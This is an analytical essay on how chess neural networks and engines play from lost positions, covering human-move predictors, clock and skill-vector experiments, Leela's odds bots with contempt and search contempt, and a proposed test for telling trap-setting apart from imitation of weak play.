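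The masters who reviewed the DeepMind model's games said it "plays optimistically" and prefers moves that give opponents difficult decisions, even if those moves are not always objectively correct. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as the model's general style, though it resembles swindling, and their examples are not from lost positions. In one game the model gave up a knight on move 11 to expose the enemy king. The sacrifice was unsound by Stockfish's evaluation, but the opponent blundered six moves later and the model won.

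The model cannot have based the sacrifice on how likely this opponent was to make a mistake, because its input contains nothing about the opponent. It would value the move the same way against a beginner and against Stockfish. Its labels also come from an engine that looks for the opponent's best reply.

Prediction errors could produce the same style. A program that plays the highest-valued move tends to pick moves that the network overrates, and the network's errors are probably largest in complicated positions. Suppose a safe move is really worth 55 percent and a sacrifice 50 percent, with typical errors of 1 point for the safe move and 10 for the sacrifice. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the program will choose the sacrifice about 31 percent of the time. Complicated positions are hard for people too, so these mistakes will often look like attempts to confuse a human opponent.

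Ruoss and colleagues printed only one loss in full, and two moments in it suggest drifting, though the paper does not discuss either. The model was playing Black and, counting the captures under way, was a knight down. On move 41 it could take a knight with a pawn or a rook. It used the rook, which let White trade a pair of rooks. The trade may have been no worse against perfect play, but it left White with a simpler win.

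By move 56 the model had only its king against a rook and a knight. White's rook was undefended, and Black could have attacked it by moving the king to d5. If White had overlooked the threat, Black would have taken the rook and drawn, because a king and knight cannot force mate against a bare king. The model moved its king to e4 instead, and White delivered mate five moves later. Almost any person trying to save the game would have attacked the rook, since it risked nothing, even though White could easily have moved the rook away and was probably a bot that would have seen the threat. All of Black's moves lost against correct play, so their labels would have been nearly the same.

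### An engine designed to exploit mistakes

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) describes a program designed to play for its opponent's errors. In the experiments, each side is a team of a strong engine and a weaker Maia network, and one of the two is chosen at random to make each move. One version of the program chooses the move with the best expected result, averaged over the possibilities that the strong or the weak opponent replies. The researchers call this a "pure tricking engine", because it looks only far enough ahead to exploit the other side's Maia.

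The tricking version scored 62.5 percent against a team led by Leela, while a version designed only to make things easier for its Maia partner scored 57.0 percent. The researchers suspected that tricking is easier because it requires less foresight. These games were not selected for lost positions, so the result does not measure swindling. But the same rule would choose move B in the example above, even if a perfect player made half of the replies.

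The tricking engine needs a prediction of human mistakes and a rule that uses the prediction to improve the result. Maia and Allie provide the prediction. A program that just plays a human-move predictor's most probable move doesn't look for opponent replies that would help it.

### Changing the clock but not the board

Dziwniel and Lu's clock experiment is the best example of a test that keeps the board the same and changes what the input implies about the player. It covered 183,426 positions in which the human was short of time. The table gives the blunder rates for the critical positions, where less than 5 percent of the starting time was left, and includes a second network of nearly the same design that did not receive the clock time as input.

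| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| The human players | 11.6% |
| Network with the true clock | 11.4% |
| Network trained without the clock | 9.5% |
| Network with a false clock showing plenty of time | 9.0% |

The network without the clock blunders too rarely because it has learned an average of calm and hurried play. The network with the false clock plays slightly better still, because its input indicates calm play. The pattern was the same when the human had between 5 and 20 percent of the time left.

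In a separate sample of more typical positions, Dziwniel and Lu varied the clock in steps. The blunder rate rose from 5.2 percent with a full clock to 8.8 percent with 2 percent of the starting time left. The gradual rise suggests that the network has learned how people respond to time pressure, rather than that the altered input disrupted its predictions.

They also tested whether their largest network's advantage over Maia-3 came from clock information. In critical time trouble, the network predicted human moves more accurately than Maia-3 by 4.9 percentage points. That lead shrank by 4.3 points when they replaced the network's information about time remaining and recent pace with information from a random position played at the same time control.

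The two samples also suggest that boards from time trouble are harder in themselves. The network still blundered on 9.0 percent of the critical ones when a false clock showed plenty of time, compared with 5.2 percent of typical boards with a full clock. A study of lost positions would face the same problem, since a model may blunder more in them simply because they are difficult.

The blunder rates come from one training run per network, although the gain in predicting human moves also appeared in three pairs of shorter runs. Dziwniel and Lu selected positions by the clock rather than by who was winning, so the experiment does not show what happens when a player is lost, but anyone could repeat it using only lost positions.

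### How Chess-GPT estimates the players' skill

A model may also infer how strong the players are from their moves. Karvonen (2024) studied this in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* using Chess-GPT, a small transformer trained on 16 million Lichess games to predict the next character of the game record. The input contains the moves but not the players' ratings. The larger of the model's two versions has 50 million parameters and makes legal moves 99.8 percent of the time.

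A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activations, tested whether the network estimates White's skill. Using activations from turns 25 to 35, the probe identified whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy. A probe on an untrained network with random weights reached 69.3 percent, so training accounts for much of this accuracy but not all of it.

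Karvonen then tested whether the estimate affects play. He averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one to get a "skill vector". He could add this vector to the network's activations during play, or subtract it from them. He ran each version in 5,000 games against Stockfish at its lowest level, which he estimated at about 1300 Elo. Some games began from the usual starting position and others after 20 random moves.

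| Start of the game | Unchanged network | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

These scores count a draw as half a win. Karvonen also stopped games after 90 turns and awarded a win to any side ahead by more than 100 centipawns, so the scores do not measure how often the network checkmated its opponent.

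Adding the vector barely helped in normal games, but in games that opened with random moves it recovered about half of the lost score. Karvonen suggested that the network treats random moves as a sign of weak players and predicts weak moves to match. His probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 games with random openings as low skill, which supports this explanation.

Carlini's puzzle test left open whether bizarre earlier moves had made GPT-3.5 imitate weaker players or had damaged its representation of the board. Karvonen's result supports imitation in his own network, because shifting its activations along a skill vector restored much of its strength. But the probe could only classify skill as high or low, so it may have classified anything unusual as low. The vector may also do more than change an estimate of skill. For example, it could raise the probability the network gives to its best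 move, which would help most on unfamiliar boards. The shift also recovered only half of the lost score, so damage to the board representation may account for some of the remaining loss.

Random moves can also leave either side ahead, so these games show how the network responds to strange play rather than to losing.

### Whether a lost position signals a weak player

Karvonen's result suggests a further hypothesis. A lost position may be evidence that the player is weak, in which case an imitator would play worse from that point on and keep losing, even if it could have defended better.

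How much a lost position reveals about a player's rating depends on how the position arose. Lichess mostly pairs players of similar strength, so strong players lose about as many games as weak ones. A position that slowly became lost over 40 moves is therefore weak evidence of the player's rating, and an early blunder is much stronger evidence. Suppose that 8 percent of players rated 1200 lose their queen for nothing in the first 15 moves, compared with 1 percent of players rated 2200. If both ratings were equally likely beforehand, a player who loses their queen this way has about an 89 percent chance of being the one rated 1200.

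Inferring a player's strength from the game so far should matter most for models like Chess-GPT, which have no ratings in their input. Allie and Maia-3 receive both players' ratings, so they should not predict a 2200-rated player's moves as if the player were rated 1200 just because that player has lost a queen. The loss could still be evidence that the player is tired, distracted or no longer trying. This kind of inference hardly applies to DeepMind's move-value model, because its labels do not depend on who is playing.

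Monroe and colleagues provide some indirect support. With ratings already in the input, adding the seven previous positions raised the accuracy of a small version of Maia-3 from 54.0 to 55.4 percent. Going back 31 positions gave no further gain. The benefit was largest for weak players, and Monroe and colleagues think the history provides information about the player. But the gain could come from recognising plans rather than from lowering an estimate of skill after a blunder.

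The remark about a "demotivated" Allie also fits the hypothesis, but several other explanations would produce the same impression:

- People may play worse when they are losing because they are discouraged. A model would then be copying their response to the situation, with no change in its estimate of their skill.
- Lost positions may be harder to play, as the time-trouble positions seem to be.
- Losing players may be short of time more often, and Allie's predictions mix their hurried moves with calmer ones.
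- The players who choose not to resign may play differently from the rest.
- Swindles cost centipawns, so deliberate risks can look like worse play.

The existing evidence makes the weak-player hypothesis plausible. Chess-GPT seems to lower its level of play to match the level its input suggests, and Dziwniel and Lu's network plays worse when its input shows little time left. Neither experiment tested whether a lost position has the same effect.

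### A test that could tell the explanations apart

A better test would start with positions that are clearly lost but not at the bottom of the scale, such as those Stockfish scores between −500 and −900 for the side to move. The researchers would give a model the same board several times, changing only the ratings or the earlier positions in its input. Since the board stays the same, the difficulty of the position could not explain a difference in play.

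They would then need to score traps. For each legal move, a model of human play can estimate how likely an opponent of a given rating is to make each reply, and Stockfish can check which replies give up the win. Adding up the probabilities of those replies gives the chance that the trap works. The scoring model should differ from the one under test, or the two may share mistakes.

*Maia-2* (2024) describes a suitable candidate for a trap scorer. The model adapts its predictions to both players' ratings, and for almost all combinations of ratings it predicts human moves better than the original Maia networks for rating bands 1100 and 1900. Its advantage is largest on human errors and blunders, which a trap scorer needs to predict.

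However, lost positions that follow unusual play may be unlike those in Maia-2's training data. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested the original Maia outside its usual range by having it share moves with Leela in games against Stockfish. Maia still favored captures and checks, as people do, but it was no more inclined than Leela to avoid moving pieces backwards, although people often overlook such moves. If the same is true of Maia-2, it would underrate traps that only a retreat can refute. Researchers could check this by comparing its predictions with the moves people played in lost games.

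With these scores, a player trying to save the game and an imitator should respond differently to changes in the input.

| Case, with the board held fixed | A win-seeking model | An imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rating for the opponent | Sets more of the traps that weaker players fall for | Does so only as far as people do |
| Lower rating for the model's own side | Plays about as well as before | Defends worse and sets the traps that weaker players like |
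| A trap that would work but that people rarely set | Sets it | Rarely sets it |
| A popular trap that seldom works | Avoids it | Often sets it |
| An earlier blunder removed from the input | Changes little | Plays better, if the weak-player hypothesis is right |

Changing the opponent's rating would be the least decisive part of the test, because people probably also take more risks against weaker players. Cases where a trap's popularity differs from its success rate would be better evidence. The researchers should record the model's probability for each move as well as the move it plays, because if the program always plays the most likely move, a trap with a 35 percent probability could go unnoticed.

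Maia-3 is well suited to the last comparison. Monroe and colleagues hid a random amount of the history in 5 percent of its training examples, so its training included some boards with few or no earlier positions. Researchers could give it a lost board with and without the blunder that led to it. If it defended better without the blunder, that would support the weak-player hypothesis, though removing the history might also remove signs of a plan or of the player's discouragement.

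Repeating the comparison at different ratings would help separate these explanations. Researchers could also apply Karvonen's probe just before and just after a blunder. A fall in the network's estimate of the player's skill would support the hypothesis, especially if adding the skill vector then improved the network's defence more than it did when the same position was reached without the blunder.

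## Networks trained to win after starting a piece down

Volunteers from the Leela project run bots on Lichess that try to win from lost positions. The bots give odds, which means they start each game without a knight, a rook, a queen or several pieces, while the human has a full set. They passed a million games in December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Unlike Maia or DeepMind's search-free model, these bots search, and their developers trained them specifically to beat players who make mistakes.

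### Contempt

The first odds bot, released in late 2023, used an ordinary Leela network. A normal search assumes the opponent will reply about as well as Leela would. When Leela starts a knight down, nearly every move therefore looks bad, and the search does little to favor complicated positions over simple ones.

Leela's developers therefore used a setting called contempt, which scores positions as if the opponent were weaker. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler compares this to telling Leela that its opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for ideas that maximise its winning chances. The first bot used a 500-point gap, based on assumed strengths of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human (Leela Chess Zero, *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, 2023).

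Contempt in Leela adjusts the separate predictions for a win, a draw and a loss. This makes it different from contempt in other engines, according to Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024). Using the separate predictions, Leela can choose a sharp position over a drawish one with the same expected score, because the sharp position gives a weaker opponent more chances to go wrong.

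Contempt worked well at knight odds without any new training. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated the bot's strength at about 2700 FIDE in blitz and 2630 in slower games. But the bot played worse when more pieces were missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that the network seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board and neglected the pawn weaknesses caused by their absence. Contempt changes how the program uses the network's predictions, but it does not correct predictions that are wrong because the position is unfamiliar.

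### Training against imitators of human play

In 2024 the volunteers began training networks for odds games. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, outlined the method in a forum discussion (Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*), and Kolby Mcgowan, who generates training games, added details.

The volunteers start with a strong Leela network and have it play a piece down against a network that imitates people. The first opponents included Maia networks, and the volunteers later trained their own imitators. They collect between 100,000 and 500,000 games and fine-tune a Leela network on them. Kaufman thought training from scratch would take millions of games.

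White always starts a piece down and plays like Leela, while Black always plays like a person. The fine-tuned network therefore learns strong play for one colour and human play for the other. Mcgowan explained that this lets the search look for moves that people are likely to miss. If the players switched colours, the network would have to infer from the board which side played like a person. The missing piece would reveal this at first, but not once the stronger player had won the material back. When the bot plays Black, the program swaps the colours before it gives the position to the network.

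The odds network also learned from game records, since Leela's networks are trained to predict moves and results. Unlike Maia, it learned from games in which the side with fewer pieces was a program trying to win. The results of those games show which of the program's lost positions a human-like opponent fails to win.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives results from before and after this training, both at knight odds. In March 2024 David Navara beat the bot that relied on contempt alone, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December 2024 Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same, had one win, six losses and seven draws against the specialised network. In the games with three minutes per player and two seconds added per move, Navara scored 75 percent and Liang 20 percent, a difference of about 430 Elo points. That estimate comes from 16 games by two people,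 so the true gain could be much smaller.

The volunteers test new versions mainly against imitators, so a network could learn to exploit mistakes that only imitators make. But Kaufman (2025) wrote in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that it seemed to make little difference whether the odds went to a human rated 2500 or to an imitator of equal strength.

### How deeper search refutes its own traps

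Leela searches by adding positions to a tree, one visit at a time. It visits the moves that look most promising for whichever side is to move. The longer it searches, the more visits it gives to the opponent's best replies, even those a person would probably miss.

Suppose a bot playing White against a human is lost but can set a trap. White's expected score is 50 percent if Black makes a natural capture and 2 percent if Black finds a quiet reply. White's alternative is a routine defence worth 5 percent. In the first ten visits, the search tries the capture seven times and the quiet move three times, so the trap averages 35.6 percent. After thousands of visits, an ordinary search has found that the quiet move is better for Black and tries little else. The trap's value falls towards 2 percent, so the bot chooses the routine defence, even though the longer search has not made the human more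 likely to find the quiet move.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) proposes a way to prevent this. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search freezes each reply's share of the visits. Later visits follow those shares, however good or bad the replies turn out to be. In the example, the capture keeps its 70 percent share, and the bot can use the extra search to find better moves for itself.

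The frozen shares come from a short search with Leela's own network, not from Maia's predictions. If that network has had odds training, its predictions for the opponent reflect human-like play, so the bot in effect models its opponent as a person who looks only a little way ahead.

Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Win percentage, ordinary search | Win percentage, search contempt |
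|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4 | 36.8 |
| 800 | 35.3 | 57.8 |
| 20,000 | 25.4 | 81.7 |

With ordinary search, the bot played worse when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800. The volunteers had therefore limited the search to about 800 positions at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. With search contempt, the bot kept improving as it searched more positions.

Joshi reports a gain of about 150 Elo points against people online. The gain against the fixed opponent in the table appears much larger. When both methods use their best setting, it is roughly 370 points if the percentages are treated as scores. He does not identify that opponent or give the number of games, and an opponent that keeps making the same kinds of mistake may be easier to exploit than a varied group of people.

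Search contempt has not solved the problem completely. Mcgowan wrote in December 2025 that freezing the replies early caused some blunders, so the bots now combine frozen shares with ordinary search. He added that the search still "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying tricks. Each bot also searches more positions once it is no longer objectively lost, when sound moves matter more and it relies less on the opponent's mistakes.

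### Avoiding exchanges

Pablo Restrepo, a player rated 2082 on Lichess, posted a game in the discussion of Nakamura's matches that shows one of the bots' habits. The bot played Black without a rook. On move 24, in a blocked position, it put a knight on e4. White offered to exchange knights by moving one to d2, and the bot retreated its knight to d6. This happened twice more, and the game ended in a draw by repetition on move 31.

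This is the opposite of Allie's willingness to trade, which one opponent criticised. Accepting the repetition also makes sense for a player who wants the best result from a lost position.

It is unclear whether these retreats were objectively worse than an exchange. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes another of Leela's knight retreats as obviously not the best move. An opponent of Leela's strength would probably have punished it, but people often don't punish such moves. The article also describes strange pawn structures that few people have experience with.

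Avoiding exchanges does not require a model of human mistakes. Kaufman argued that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4 against any opponent, including an engine. Joshi's experiment is stronger evidence that the bots depend on mistakes, because the same bot scored worse when an ordinary search found better replies for its opponent.

Some bad moves are blunders rather than attempted traps. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025) includes a one-minute game in which the queen-odds bot moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could take it, and went on to lose. Kaufman replied that the bots occasionally make inexplicable blunders like this, and that he did not know whether search contempt, the network or some other fault was responsible.

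### Results at different odds

The table gives results from the project's posts and from Kaufman's forum messages.

| Missing piece | Opponent | Time for the human | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
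| Rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Two knights | Mostly juniors in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |
| Queen | Jaan Ehlvest, rated 2532 | 3 minutes | 3 wins, 1 loss |

The Jerusalem games are the best evidence because they took place at a chess club, where the organisers could prevent cheating, and the players could win prize money. The other results are informal reports by the project's own members of online games against people who chose to play. Kaufman also adjusted some of the ratings behind the blitz results.

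Human opponents' thinking time made a large difference. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was 2909 in blitz and 2321 in the slower Jerusalem games, though Leela played quickly in both. People with more time make fewer of the mistakes that the bots need to win.

Kaufman estimated that a fair opponent at slow time controls would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2000 at two-knight odds. Leela's performance ratings in Jerusalem were 2321 and 1743, respectively. He allowed for the many young players, who were probably stronger than their ratings, but did not measure that effect.

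He also noticed that Leela's performance rating at rook odds was higher against titled players, at 2417. He suggested that weaker players accept early draws by repetition while stronger players play on. The results do not support this, since titled players drew 5 of their 17 games and the others drew 3 of 14. Underrated juniors could also explain the difference, and the samples are small.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat a bot over 30 consecutive blitz games. The bot started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without the queenside knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86 percent in its first 300 games against grandmasters and international masters, who had three minutes per game. Kaufman then added a second per move, and the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won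 the prize with a total score of 20–14.

People needed more than 70 moves on average to beat the bot in this challenge. It often aimed for blocked positions in which the human could make progress only by giving material back. Some players then failed to win endgames in which they were still about a piece ahead.

The bots win by gradually outplaying their opponents as well as through sudden traps. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat the bot at rook odds had a Lichess accuracy score of at least 97 percent, while some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 percent. Leela typically reduced its deficit until a serious mistake by its opponent made the game close, and then won because the opponent made further small errors. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) described human losses as a mixture of gradual outplaying and tactical blunders. He thought that at full queen odds, the human usually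 has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose.

### A fortress against Stockfish

A player can save a game that an engine evaluates as lost without a swindle, by building a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break down. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a computer tournament game in which Leela, using a transformer with 190 million parameters, drew against Stockfish this way. Stockfish scored one position from the game at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for over 100 moves.

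Monroe and Chalmers later gave that position to a different transformer, with 243 million parameters. Without searching, it assigned 92.8 percent probability to the only drawing move, king to g7. It put the chances of a win, a draw and a loss at 2.2, 76.3 and 21.5 percent, an expected score of about 40 percent. Stockfish's evaluation, converted with the Lichess formula, gives the defender only 7 percent. The transformer's training data came from Leela's games against itself, so it did not include Stockfish's mistaken evaluations of fortresses.

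A swindle needs the opponent to make a mistake, whereas a sound fortress holds against every reply. Once Leela had reached the drawn position, Stockfish could not have won. If the game had been lost earlier, Stockfish must have made a mistake that allowed the fortress, but Leela's defence would be a swindle only if Leela had chosen its moves because Stockfish was likely to err.

### What a plain predictor lacks

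The odds bots combine a result to maximise, a model of the opponent's mistakes and a search. Other systems have some of these.

| System | Chooses moves for the result? | Models the opponent's mistakes? | Searches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, playing its most probable move | No | Can predict them, but does not use them | No |
| DeepMind's search-free model | Yes, by the engine's evaluation | No | No |
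| Allie with search | Yes, while staying close to human moves | Can predict them, but its search looks for good replies | Yes |
| Ordinary Leela | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leela odds bots | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Maia can predict the opponent's mistakes as easily as its own, but it does not search ahead or choose moves by their results.

A programmer could therefore try to make Maia-3 set traps without training it further. For each legal move, the program would average Stockfish's evaluations of the positions after the opponent's possible replies, weighting each by how likely Maia-3 thinks the reply is, much as in the proposed test for traps. It would then play the move with the best average. With 30 legal moves and 30 replies to each, this takes about 900 evaluations. The tricking engine in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* used a similar rule.

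The program could also use Maia-3's predicted results instead of Stockfish's evaluations. These predictions allow for later human mistakes, but they also assume that the bot's side will keep playing like a person, and resignations and overrated moves distort them in the ways already described.

Such a program would probably have some success, because the first odds bot, an ordinary Leela network with contempt, did well at knight odds without new training and with a much cruder model of the opponent than Maia-3's. But a program that looks only one reply ahead would miss traps that take several moves to prepare, and could do little to outplay someone gradually. Maia-3's predictions may also be unreliable in the strange positions that the program would seek out. The ordinary Leela network had that problem when its bishops were missing, and the volunteers trained new networks to overcome it.
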